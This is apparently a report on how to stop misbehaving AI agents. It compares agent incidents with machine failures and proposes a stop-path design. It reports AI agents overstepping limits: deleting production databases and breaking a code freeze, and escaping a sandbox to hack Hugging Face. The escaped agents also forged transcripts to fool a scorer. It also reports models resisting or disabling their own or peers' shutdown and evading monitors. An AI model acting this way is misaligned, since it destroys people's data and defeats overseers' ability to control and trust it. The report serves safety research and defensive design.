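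5. Railway's server deleted the volume at once, without asking for confirmation. The backups stored with it went too.

Crane said the deletion took nine seconds. A person watching would have had to spot the command, realize that the volume's long identifier belonged to the live service, and stop Cursor before it sent the request. By comparison, the crew of flight 302 needed at least 35 seconds to reach for a cutout they had been told about. Once Railway had accepted the request, killing Cursor would not have stopped the deletion, because Railway's computers did the rest of the work.

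Speed matters even when an agent deletes things one by one. Fadilpašić (2026), in *'I broke something'*, reports that an agent running in Anthropic's Claude Code deleted 48,000 files in just over 100 seconds. At a steady rate, a user who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost almost 4,800 files, and one who took three minutes would have lost them all.

### What could have saved the data

A token limited to managing domains would have prevented the deletion. Crane complained that Railway's tokens all carried full authority. Railway's Abdelwahab replied in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that narrower tokens existed but that the setup process did not make the choice obvious. The narrower tokens he lists confine the holder to a particular area, such as one workspace or one project, but do not seem to limit the actions allowed there. A token for the live project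 might therefore still have been able to delete its storage.

Some critics said PocketOS had given the agent too much access. "Didn't give it access, it found it," Crane answered, according to Information Age. But an agent can use any credential it can read, whatever its user intended, so a company has to treat every token on the machine as part of the agent's permissions. The confirmation step Crane wanted would also have limited those permissions, if the agent could not confirm the action itself.

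A delay would have made the deletion reversible without blocking it. Railway already kept volumes deleted through its website recoverable for 48 hours, but the older programming interface that the agent used had no such delay. Railway has since added it there. Crane discovered the loss the same day, so 48 hours would have been enough, but the deletion would still have been permanent if nobody had noticed it for three days.

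Separate backups are the one safeguard that this incident tested. The ordinary backups depended on the same volume as the data, so one request removed both, a common-cause failure. Abdelwahab says the request made the backups "look unavailable", which leaves open whether Railway's server had erased or only hidden them. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site. In a message on 27 April, quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Crane wrote that the company had recovered the data.

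The restoration took about an hour, according to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, but PocketOS waited three days for it. Railway said a support engineer had thought someone was already handling the case (Chandler, 2026, *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*). In the meantime, PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup. Customers arrived at rental firms that had no record of their bookings, and Crane spent the Saturday rebuilding records from payments, calendars and emails.

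Chandler describes a similar loss at DataTalks.Club, where a Claude Code agent deleted the production database and Amazon's cloud service restored it within 24 hours. The founder, Alexey Grigorev, responded by storing backups in more places, turning on deletion protection and testing every day that he could restore the data, which serves as a proof test of the backups. These measures protect the data but do not change the agent. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* describes a worse outcome, in which a finished season could not air.

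### The Replit code freeze

In an earlier incident, a written prohibition failed to stop an agent. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was testing an agent from Replit, a company that makes coding tools, and had declared a "code and action freeze" that was supposed to prevent changes to the live system. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent made changes anyway and wiped records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent could evidently still write to the database during the freeze, which made the freeze an instruction rather than an interlock.

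### Why a confession is not a cause

News reports widely quoted apologies from all three agents. Replit's agent called its action "a catastrophic failure on my part". Cursor's listed its rules and said it had violated every one. A model writes an apology the same way it writes other text, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. When an upset user asks why it broke the rules, it is likely to accept the premise and apologize, whether or not the apology identifies the cause. Futurism cautioned that Crane's account relied heavily on the agent's self-diagnosis.

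The apologies also contain specific problems:

- Yue said that compaction had removed her instruction. The agent told her, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it," according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*. It might have been repeating what her question had just told it, or reading the old conversation from disk. The answer does not show that the instruction was in the model's input when the deletions began.
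- Cursor's agent quoted a rule against destructive *git* commands, which change a project's stored code. Deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the action broke the spirit of this rule but not its wording.
- Replit's agent said that the database could not be rolled back. That was untrue, as HackerNoon notes, and a user who believed it might have given up on recovering the data.

An agent's statement can still be a useful lead. The Cursor agent said it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging, and an investigator could check whether it had looked up the volume first. Statements about what an agent did are easier to check than statements about why, because commands leave records. The OpenClaw agent also promised not to repeat the mistake and said it had saved a new rule in its memory. But that rule is more text for the model to follow, like the rule that had just failed.

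The following records would be better evidence:

| Question | Record that could answer it |
|---|---|
| Did compaction remove Yue's instruction? | The summary saved in OpenClaw's session transcript |
| Why did her stop messages fail? | The harness's queue setting, and the times at which it received each message and passed it to the model |
| What deleted the PocketOS volume? | Railway's log of the request, including the token and the time |
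| How did the agent get the token? | Cursor's record of the files it opened and the commands it ran |
| Did the agent have the safety rules? | The complete input to the model just before the deletion |

These records show what happened more reliably than why the model did it. If the input contained the rule and the model still issued the command, investigators know that the rule didn't stop it, but not what inside the model led to the command. To test an explanation, they could run the same model many times on the saved input, with and without the suspected cause, and compare how often it issues the command. Hager did something similar when he retyped the Therac-25 edit until the malfunction appeared.

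The reliability of a record also depends on where it is stored. OpenClaw keeps its transcripts on the computer where the agent runs, according to OpenClaw's *Agent Runtime*, so an agent with broad access to that computer might be able to change them. Railway's log was on another company's servers, and Railway published the deletion request. That makes the request the best-established fact in the PocketOS case, and it doesn't depend on the agent's account.

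## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: from first alert to shutdown

On 20 July 2026, OpenAI discovered, partly from another company's records, that its own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. The break-in had ended a week earlier. OpenAI had begun stopping the agents only on 19 July, because of an alert about its own systems. Three weeks before that, its staff had first decided that a stop was unnecessary.

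The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. It ran each agent in a *sandbox*, a closed environment meant to keep it off the internet. The agents got out through an internal service that supplied them with software packages. They then entered Hugging Face's systems using access keys that other people had left exposed online. There they ran commands on 41 servers and copied four private code repositories. Most of these agents ran on an unreleased research model, and a few on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

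### Twenty-two days from alert to stop

The technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 gives this sequence, with times in UTC:

| Date | What the agents did | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network, which set off an alert | Traced the scan to ExploitGym; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package service until it failed | Took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
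| 7 July | – | Resumed cybersecurity evaluations |
| 8 July | Reached the internet through the rebuilt service | – |
| 11–13 July | Compromised parts of Hugging Face | – |
| 19 July, 12:03 | Set off an alert about unusual activity on internal accounts | Began to investigate |
| 19 July, 14:43 | Read 956 stored secrets | – |
| 19 July, 17:37 | – | Began stopping the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | – | Blocked all new ExploitGym launches |
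| 23 July | – | Reported all workloads of the research model's family shut down |
| 25 July | – | Stopped all training and use of the research model and its derivatives |
| 29 July | – | Found and shut down one more checkpoint, a saved version of a model from that family |

Many of the agents had stopped a week before OpenAI acted. Two members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined the agents' behavior at OpenAI's invitation. Their paper, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reports that a large fraction of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 on 12 July. The investigators think an outside process killed them but don't know which, and OpenAI's timeline has no entry for it. The remaining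 agents continued until Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July.

### Detection, authority, tooling and inventory

OpenAI had to notice the activity, decide to stop it, identify everything that needed stopping and carry out the stop. It had trouble with each of these tasks at a different point in the incident.

OpenAI's report lists no alert between 5 and 19 July, although the agents reached the internet on 8 July and had administrator control of the package service by 13 July. The company monitored its models' *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out as it works, but it had concentrated on internal coding work rather than research runs like these. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, points out that the monitoring failed to alert the researchers running the test. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the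 break-in, OpenAI contacted it as a customer concerned about its own data.

The alert on 19 July concerned the agents' activity on OpenAI's own systems. If the agents had not touched those systems, OpenAI might have learned of its role from Hugging Face, whose investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server.

On 27 June, by contrast, responders correctly linked the scan to agents that were using the package service as a message board and as a route into the network. The response still failed because nobody who understood this evidence had both the power and the duty to order a stop. OpenAI does not explain the on-call staff's reasoning, but a hacking test is supposed to produce suspicious traffic, so the alert would have been easy to dismiss. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* notes that an internal team had seen the message board and forbidden internet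 access a month earlier. Yet on 5 July, the leaders responsible for incident response were still unaware of the messages' significance.

Staff removed a credential that the agents had shared, fixed the weaknesses the agents had found in the service, and let the evaluations resume two days after the takedown. These repairs did not address the agents' tendency to look for new weaknesses, and the agents were on the internet again within about a day. AECL had made a similar mistake with the Therac-25 when it repaired one suspected fault and left the machine without an independent stop.

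Inadequate tools were part of the problem on 19 July. Responders took 5 hours and 34 minutes to stop the first runs after the alert. OpenAI does not say how much of that time went into diagnosis, so its tools may not explain the whole delay. But it did not completely block new launches until the next day, and it has since started building a way to halt evaluations across the company, which suggests that responders had no quick way to do so. During the delay, the agents took control of a machine underneath their sandbox and created a new administrator account.

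OpenAI reported the whole model family shut down on 23 July, but a checkpoint from that family turned up on 29 July. It had received little traffic and was missing from the company's inventory. A command to halt every run of a model will miss any copy the company does not know about.

The inventory also has to include what the agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material left by earlier agents and used it to regain administrator access. Stopping a run did not undo the access it had gained, just as cutting off MCAS did not return the 737's stabilizer to its starting position. In the first hours of 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts and shut down six programs that the agents had created. They also disabled 311 storage areas used for messages.

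### Agents that were supposed to be separate

OpenAI had given each agent its own sandbox, but all of them fetched packages from the same service, and many used the same credential. The agents discovered they could leave notes for each other on that service. Removing the shared credential in early July did not stop this, because any agent that could install packages could also leave a message. Wijk and colleagues counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files from 8 to 13 July. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

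A simple calculation shows why this mattered. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out alone. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70.

If the agents are separate, an average of 1.2 get out. If a successful agent can tell all the others, and they can all use its method, the average is about 840. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented, and real agents differ in ability and in the time they get. But the shared service acts like the coupling factor in a common-cause failure, because it lets all the agents use what one discovers.

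The agents did not act as checks on each other either. Of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined in. Many had written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. The investigators found three to six cases in which an agent considered telling a human, but no case in which an agent did so. Agents that share a model and training are likely to share weaknesses, so adding more of them provides little independent oversight.

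The monitoring tool was not fully independent of the agents. The secrets they read at 14:43 on 19 July included credentials for its sensors. The tool had already raised the alarm 2 hours and 40 minutes earlier, and OpenAI does not report that the agents used these credentials. But an agent that obtained them before its first suspicious action might have been able to interfere with the alarm. Similarly, the Triton intruders could overwrite only the controllers whose key switch staff had left in "program".

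### What OpenAI changed and what it promised

OpenAI lists most of its remedies under the heading "changes made", but its wording shows that several were unfinished when the report came out:

| Remedy | Status in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought monitoring of training and evaluations for its most advanced models | In use, with extension to all runs that have tools under way |
| Round-the-clock paging for the most severe alerts, with power for paged staff to end the run | In use |
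| A pause unless staff can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false | In force as an instruction to staff |
| Tools to find and halt runs by workload, agent or evaluation type | In development |
| Automatic termination if paged staff do not answer | In development |
| Rules on which behavior requires escalation and who can order a pause | In development |

Under the new 30-minute rule, a run may continue only if staff can show that nothing is wrong, whereas in June the run continued because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had covered the 19 July alert and staff had been paged at once, they would have had to pause the runs by 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the secrets.

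The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a false alert. The scan on 27 June was real, so a strict reading would have required a pause. But staff could also have called the alert false because a known hacking test had caused it. OpenAI's planned escalation rules should reduce this ambiguity, because they will list attempts to cross a boundary and unauthorized communication between agents as triggers. The deadline could also encourage staff to dismiss an alert they have not had time to understand. That risk is smaller if a pause causes little disruption and researchers can resume the run afterward.

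OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents wrote openly about what they were doing. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents tried to disguise their commands but made little effort to disguise their reasoning. However, OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for, and the outside investigators did not assess OpenAI's safeguards. The monitoring would also be less useful with a model that did not write down its intentions.

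Automatic termination would end the run if nobody answered the page. The agents, however, treated silence among themselves as permission to proceed. They coordinated with messages such as "HOLD" and "VETO", and one agent announced a risky step, waited about 40 seconds for objections and went ahead when none arrived.

The halting tools will also need protection from the agents. On 19 July, the agents had administrator control of part of OpenAI's cloud systems, so a stop command that depended on those systems might have failed. OpenAI writes that safeguards should be independent and that models may attack the controls, but it does not say where the halting tools will run or which credentials they will use.

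### How OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on a third company's service. By the time they contacted Hugging Face, it had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation and had also found the same storage account. Because the two companies made the same connection from separate records, the agents' responsibility is much better established than the cause of the Bookout crash.

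It is harder to establish why the agents behaved this way. OpenAI blames impossible tasks, models trained to be persistent, and messages that drew more agents in. Its best evidence is for the role of the tasks. The 198 ExploitGym problems that no model had ever solved made up 22% of its 898 problems but 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board when they had more time to work.

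The company then tested part of its explanation with the kind of experiment suggested earlier for the PocketOS incident. It measured how often models attacked systems outside their task, first with the simple instructions it uses for research models and then with the harness and instructions it gives customers. In preliminary results, the rate was more than a hundred times lower with the latter. The result supports the view that the setup mattered, but outsiders have not repeated the test, and it does not explain how the tendency arose in training.

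OpenAI found a partial answer when it reviewed its training runs. In some tasks, the intended tools were missing or broken, and models that solved the problem by probing the surrounding systems still received a reward. This probing became more frequent during a training run that contributed to the research model.

Because OpenAI had an interest in how people would judge its conduct, its admissions, such as the one about its decision of 27 June, are more credible than its assurances about the new safeguards.

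### Six days on OpenAI's premises

The outside inquiry by Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked, whereas OpenAI wrote that they were trying to find the solutions online. The agents had already found a way to generate the answers, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained legitimately. An AI classified 100 agents that joined the attack by their main goal. It labeled about 60 as seeking information about the scorer and about 30 as seeking solutions or other agents' records. The investigators did not have time to check these labels in detail.

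The investigators worked at OpenAI for six days over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. They accepted no payment, though OpenAI gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000. On the first two visits they received about 285 transcripts, which later turned out to cover only about 30% of the agents' activity in the attack. On the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300. The investigators then drew 100 messages at random, identified the agent behind 99 of them, and estimated that they now had a little over 90% of the activity on the message board. Without such a check, outsiders can't tell how much of an incident a company has shown them.

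The investigators' agreement with OpenAI covered seven questions about the agents' behavior between 26 June and 13 July. It excluded the safeguards, the company's response and the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. The stop timeline from 19 July onward therefore relies on OpenAI's own account. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text, though the investigators say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. They acknowledged that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders had affected some of their drafting decisions.

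METR had asked for more. In late July, it called on AI companies to log such incidents and let independent researchers lead, or at least thoroughly review, investigations of the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists the access that METR considered necessary, and the August inquiry had only some of it:

| Access METR called for | What the August inquiry had |
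|---|---|
| Running all the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, because OpenAI had locked down the main research model |
| Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, but no direct access to OpenAI's systems |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data | None, because the origin of the behavior in training was out of scope |

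METR acknowledged that a full investigation could take weeks or months. The experts in Bookout had about 18 months with Toyota's source code. They got access through a lawsuit, whereas METR and Redwood depended on OpenAI's invitation.

### When the transcript is false

The agents had also falsified some of the evidence. To fool the scorer, they developed ways to make a transcript show a different command from the one that ran, or a different result from the one it returned. Wijk and colleagues found such changes in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All were small, easily recognized tests, but a more careful forgery would have been harder to find. The investigators found no sign that an agent had rewritten earlier entries.

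OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs shown to its graders and monitors. That seems to conflict with the outside findings, unless OpenAI meant only that no agent had altered a log after it was written. An unaltered log can still be wrong if the agent controls the system that supplies its data. The same concern applied to the Lexus hybrid's crash recorder.

As in the Lexus case, the investigators could compare separate records, and the message board, the transcripts and Hugging Face's own findings agreed on the main events. But the agents had gained administrator access to the service that held the message board before OpenAI copied the board on 20 July, so the investigators could not rule out that its records had been altered. A log therefore has to be stored out of the agent's reach and also record commands at a point the agent does not control.

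The analysis also had an independence problem, because the investigators relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. Most transcripts were far too long for the three investigators to read themselves. The model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was studying. In one case, it described a malicious change to Hugging Face's code without making clear that the change was deceptive. The investigators didn't see it lie but said they might not have noticed if it had. Using a model from another developer for part of the work would have been a useful check.

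### Regulators begin to ask

Public authorities can demand records that a company would not volunteer. Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI the week it published its report, and Axios reported that other states had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

In October, the European Commission's AI Office sent requests for information to OpenAI and to Anthropic, whose Claude model had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. The requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring of how models are used. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) relays a report that the office had found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient.

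Formal investigations could follow in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission had sent the requests and was assessing the replies. If the Commission finds a breach of the AI Act, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

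It is unclear whether the Act applies. It exempts research, and legal experts doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the escapes could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August, four days after OpenAI shut down the last checkpoint.

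## What the cases share and where AI agents differ from machines

The OpenAI agents could hide notes and forge records, which no car or reactor can do, but attempts to stop them ran into some familiar problems. The table compares them with the other main cases:

| Case | What had to stop | What the stop path shared | What ended the event | How firmly the cause is known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota Camry | An open throttle | Most fail-safes ran inside the task that set the throttle | The crash | Disputed; inferred by exclusion |
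| Lexus ES 350 | An engine with a trapped accelerator | The brakes' power assist needed engine vacuum | The crash | Strong evidence for the floor mat |
| 737 MAX, flight 302 | MCAS | Its cutout also disconnected the pilots' electric trim | The crash | Firm on MCAS; crew's part disputed |
| Therac-25, Tyler | A beam of the wrong strength | One program positioned the turntable and checked it | Automatic cutoff, after the overdose | Firm; a physicist reproduced the fault |
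| Salem | A nuclear reaction | Both breakers had the same design and poor maintenance | Manual trip through a different device | Firm on the breakers; exact mechanism uncertain |
| Triton | A chemical process, if it became dangerous | One programming function could alter all three processors | Automatic shutdown after a failed check | Firm on the malware; intent only alleged |
| Uber, Tempe | A moving car | Little, but Uber had switched off Volvo's separate braking system | The collision | Firm, from the car's data |
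| Cruise | A car dragging a pedestrian | The choice to move relied on the tracking that had lost her | A check on the wheels | Firm, from Cruise's data |
| OpenClaw | A loop deleting email | Stop messages went through the same harness and model | The user killed the processes | Partly known |
| PocketOS | One deletion request | The ordinary backups were on the deleted volume | The deletion finished | Firm on the request, not on the agent's reasons |
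| OpenAI–Hugging Face | Hundreds of agents | Possibly cloud systems that the agents partly controlled | An unexplained halt, Hugging Face's lockout and OpenAI's shutdown | Firm on the events, less so on the motives |

### What the failures have in common

In most of these cases, the fault also affected something the stop needed, as with the Camry's fail-safes and Yue's stop messages. Salem and Petro Rabigh were vulnerable because safeguards that engineers had counted as separate were linked.

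Most of the stops that cut an event short either came from outside the faulty system, as when Yue killed the processes, or worked on a different principle, like Salem's manual trip. Some, such as Cruise's wheel check, worked partly by luck.

Triton does not fit the pattern, because the safety controllers put the plant in its safe state twice despite the tampering. The failure was restarting the plant without finding the intruders. Tempe is also an exception, because Volvo's emergency braking was independent but Uber had turned it off. The Lexus is a partial exception, because shifting into neutral had saved an earlier driver. An independent safeguard therefore helps only if it stays on and the operator can find it.

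All of these cases became known because something went wrong. Stops that work, such as the fuses that blew in the Therac-20, attract little attention, so the comparison can show how stops fail but not how often.

### Perez's count of AI incidents

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of reported harms, to try to measure how often anyone stops a harmful AI system. The study excluded incidents in which AI was incidental, leaving 1,213 of 1,400. Nothing stopped the system in 972 of these, about 80%. Companies, government agencies, courts and service providers stopped the system in 209 of the other 241, and a technical cutoff inside the system stopped it in 32.

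The 241 include stops that came only after people had died, such as Uber's suspension of testing after the Tempe crash and the grounding of the 737 MAX. A stop therefore prevented the harm in fewer than 20% of incidents.

In 340 of the 972 unstopped incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the other 632, a stop was possible, but legal or institutional authority was missing in 506 cases and technology in 126. Among *agentic* systems, which pursue a goal over several steps with little supervision, technology was missing more often than authority, in 30 of 35 cases. But 23 of those 30 involved vehicles or robots and only six involved software agents, so this is weak evidence about agents like OpenClaw.

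Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex classified every incident separately, and Perez resolved their disagreements under rules set in advance. The models agreed in about 80% of incidents on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop was feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases on which the models had agreed, most of them difficult, and found that five needed correction. The models were also less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was, which affects the finding about agentic systems. The large number of legal gaps is partly due to a decision to count deepfakes and similar content as a legal problem.

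### Many copies, many owners

Stopping a Camry's one engine removes the danger, but a company may run a thousand copies of an agent at once. Any copy that responders miss can keep running, as OpenAI found with its overlooked checkpoint.

But a stop that covers every copy can be too broad. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. Perez reports that Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone and did not fully restore access until 1 July. The better a company can separate its copies by user, task or version, the more harmless work it can leave running.

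Agents also act through systems that belong to other people, whereas a plant's operator usually controls the valve that has to close. Perez argues that an agent's developer, the company using it and the infrastructure provider can each stop only part of the system. Each therefore needs a stop mechanism for its part, and the three need to coordinate.

The person closest to the danger may have no access to the agent. Perez imagines an agent that lets an internet-connected oven overheat while the only person at home is a child without an account. Anyone can press an escalator's stop button, but letting anyone stop an agent has risks. In one documented case, an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges to a stranger who had merely copied the owner's display name. A remote stop therefore has to check who is using it without locking out people who need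 it in an emergency.

### Unfinished work and little time

Stopping a lathe's spindle stops the cutting, but killing an agent's process can leave behind scheduled tasks, jobs on other companies' servers and credentials that still work. Perez compares this to a chemical plant, which operators have to shut down in a set order because an abrupt halt can cause the release they want to prevent. An agent halted while moving records between two databases, for example, might leave some of them in neither. Responders therefore need a record of the tasks the agent has started and a safe order in which to cancel or finish them.

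Agents can also act faster than people can react, as happened at PocketOS. Limits on irreversible actions therefore have to be in place before the agent starts.

Slow failures are also difficult because an agent may drift from its task through a series of small steps, none of which seems serious enough to justify a stop. Perez cites a study in which a simple monitor detected about 95% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every two seconds, that is about seven seconds' warning, which is enough for an automatic stop but not for most people to react.

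### Agents that take the stop into account

An AI agent can read that a shutdown is coming and change what it does next, whereas a worn breaker behaves the same whether or not someone plans to open it.

Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues tested whether thirteen models would allow themselves to be shut down while solving a series of math problems. Partway through, the models learned that asking for the next problem would shut them down. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, avoided the shutdown and kept answering in 88% to 95% of runs. When the user told them to allow it, the rate fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over everything else. Perez adds that most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown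 was in the system prompt, the standing instructions where developers usually put such rules.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* argues that conflicting instructions explain this behavior better than a drive to survive. In a similar test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in 7% of runs. That rate rose to 84% with an advance warning to comply, and to 100% of 1,000 runs when the instructions gave shutdown priority and explained how to comply. The model still complied every time when told it would be wiped and replaced.

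This is good evidence against a strong survival drive in these models. But an agent that resists shutdown only to finish its task still fails to stop, and someone who needs to stop it quickly may not have time to explain how the new instruction ranks against the old ones.

Models can also interfere with another model's shutdown. *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (Kahn, 2026) describes a study from UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz. Seven models received routine jobs at a fictional company, such as grading another model's work or managing the server that held its files. Doing the job properly would lead to the other model's shutdown or deletion. Nobody asked the models to prevent this, but all seven did so in some runs, for example by inflating grades, disabling the shutdown or copying the other model elsewhere. In 99.7% of trials, Gemini 3 Flash disabled the shutdown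 of a model it had worked well with. Claude Haiku 4.5 openly refused the job and argued that the other model deserved an appeal.

Knowing about another model also made some models protect themselves more. Gemini 3 Pro disabled its own shutdown in 31% of runs when another model was present and in 1% when alone. *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* reports a separate experiment in which the rate rose from 1% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 2% to 83% for Gemini 3 Flash. Some models in that experiment complied fully.

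A replication, *Peer preservation in LLMs*, mostly confirmed the direction of the California results in five models, but not their size. Its rates for Gemini 3 Flash differed from the original ones by more than 20 percentage points, and the original researchers also got different results when they retested that model. The replication then replaced the other model with a human employee who would be fired. The models protected the person about as much, so a special loyalty among AIs is an unlikely explanation. Whatever the cause, a company should not let one model decide alone whether another has to stop.

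### The objection that the tests are artificial

These experiments create a conflict on purpose, and the models sometimes raise that possibility themselves. Gemini did so in 89% of the runs where it had been told in advance to comply but did not do so at once, questioning whether the shutdown message was part of the challenge. Thorstad also points out that the math test involved no significant harm and covered only one task, and that stubborn resistance appeared mainly in one model. Thorstad asks whether such results support fears of an existential catastrophe, which would require much stronger evidence than a decision to design for resistance.

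Resistance seems rarer in realistic settings. Kahn reports that Google DeepMind researchers found almost no scheming for self-preservation unless the prompt stressed how important the goal was, which business prompts rarely do. Elstner, summarizing what appears to be the same work, gives a rate near zero, except for one model that reached 3% in one of four settings. But Dawn Song, who led the California study, said that her team's prompts had not stressed the goal. Her team also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, when run in harnesses that companies use, frequently copied another model's files.

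Newer models have improved on some of the older tests. Perez notes that in a 2025 simulation by Anthropic, leading models blackmailed an executive to avoid decommissioning in 79% to 96% of runs. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, write that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on that problem, but they also found other failures. In one simulation, GPT-5.5 found signs of fraud on its user's laptop. The user told it to stop taking actions, but it later sent a warning to investors. Readers may sympathize with the warning, but the user's stop command failed. Lynch and colleagues caution that they searched for such failures deliberately, so their rates do not apply to ordinary use.

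Records of real use are harder to interpret. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The AI kill switch just got harder to find* that a British think tank found 698 cases of misaligned or deceptive behavior in 180,000 transcripts, or about 0.4%. That figure covers much more than resistance to a stop. Perez found only two incidents of such resistance. In one, a Cruise robotaxi pulled away from a police officer, and in the other, a Grok chatbot kept returning to a political topic after attempts to correct it. The data ended in May 2026, before the OpenAI incident.

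A low average rate of resistance can also hide a serious weakness, because people mostly try to stop an agent when it is already misbehaving. Suppose 1% of runs go wrong, and the agent resists a stop in a tenth of those and in no others. It would resist in only 0.1% of all runs, but the stop would fail in 10% of the runs that needed it. The simple formulas for shutdown systems do not cover this case, because they assume the fault in the stop is unrelated to the reason for using it.

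### KILLBENCH: halting an agent from outside

The tests in which Lee and colleagues planted halt messages in web pages form a benchmark called KILLBENCH. It measures how often an agent on a harmful task stops as soon as it reads the message, leaving out runs in which the agent had already refused. Without a message, between 38% and 99.5% of the harmful tasks ran to the end, depending on the model. The four types of message gave these results:

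| Type of message | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed (79% with no message) |
|---|---|---|
| Text that software had optimized against several models | 47% | 22% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 23% | 1.6% |
| Computer-generated string of characters | 4% | 48% |

Results varied widely around the averages. One combination of model and message reached 98%, but advance instructions to ignore such messages made agents much harder to halt. With the optimized text, for example, one model's halts fell from 71% of all runs to 31%.

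Interrupting harmless agents is a serious drawback for a website, which has legitimate visitors. It would matter less for an owner's emergency stop, which should stop the agent whatever it is doing. But an emergency stop has to be far more reliable than these messages. The single shutdown channel in the earlier example failed in fewer than one in 100 demands, while the best of the messages failed more than half the time. The comparison is rough, because many of the KILLBENCH agents had instructions designed to get around their safeguards.

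Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once and tested the harmless tasks on a single model. Halt rates would probably be lower in ordinary use, because some agents would never load the page that holds the message or would drop the message from their input.

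## A stop path for an AI agent, part by part

Suppose a company runs an AI agent that answers customers' email, changes the company's code and updates its customer database. A stop path for this agent has to work even when the model and the harness are both misbehaving. The design in this section has ten parts, and each addresses a weakness in an earlier case. The company, its costs and its rates of work are invented.

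Perez lists six sites where someone can halt a running agent: the model, the interfaces to its tools, the server that runs its harness, the servers that run the model, the processors beneath them, and the power supply. A halt at any one site is incomplete because, for example, if the company shuts down the harness's server, the program can start again elsewhere. A company that rents its model usually controls only the tool interfaces and the harness's server, so the design concentrates on those two.

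### The gateway, the supervisor and the stop command

Every tool call goes through a *gateway*, a small program that holds the passwords for the mail server, the code repository and the database. The gateway forwards the calls it accepts, and the agent never receives the passwords. The company must also keep other credentials off the agent's machine, because the PocketOS agent found its token in a file unrelated to its task.

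The gateway receives commands from a *supervisor*, a program that runs on a separate host with its own credentials. The agent cannot log in to that host. The Camry's fail-safes lacked this separation because they ran inside the task they were guarding. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority likewise recommends that kill switches for OpenClaw run in a layer that the agent cannot tamper with, according to Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026).

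A person's stop command goes to the supervisor and never enters the agent's messages. Yue's commands failed because they went to the same harness that was deleting her email. The command should take one click and no special wording. Staff should use the same button for routine pauses so that, unlike Lexus drivers, they don't have to learn a second procedure in an emergency. The supervisor uses the company's normal login to check who is giving the command.

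When they receive a stop, the gateway rejects all further calls and the supervisor kills the harness on its host. If one of these actions failed, the other would still end most of the agent's activity.

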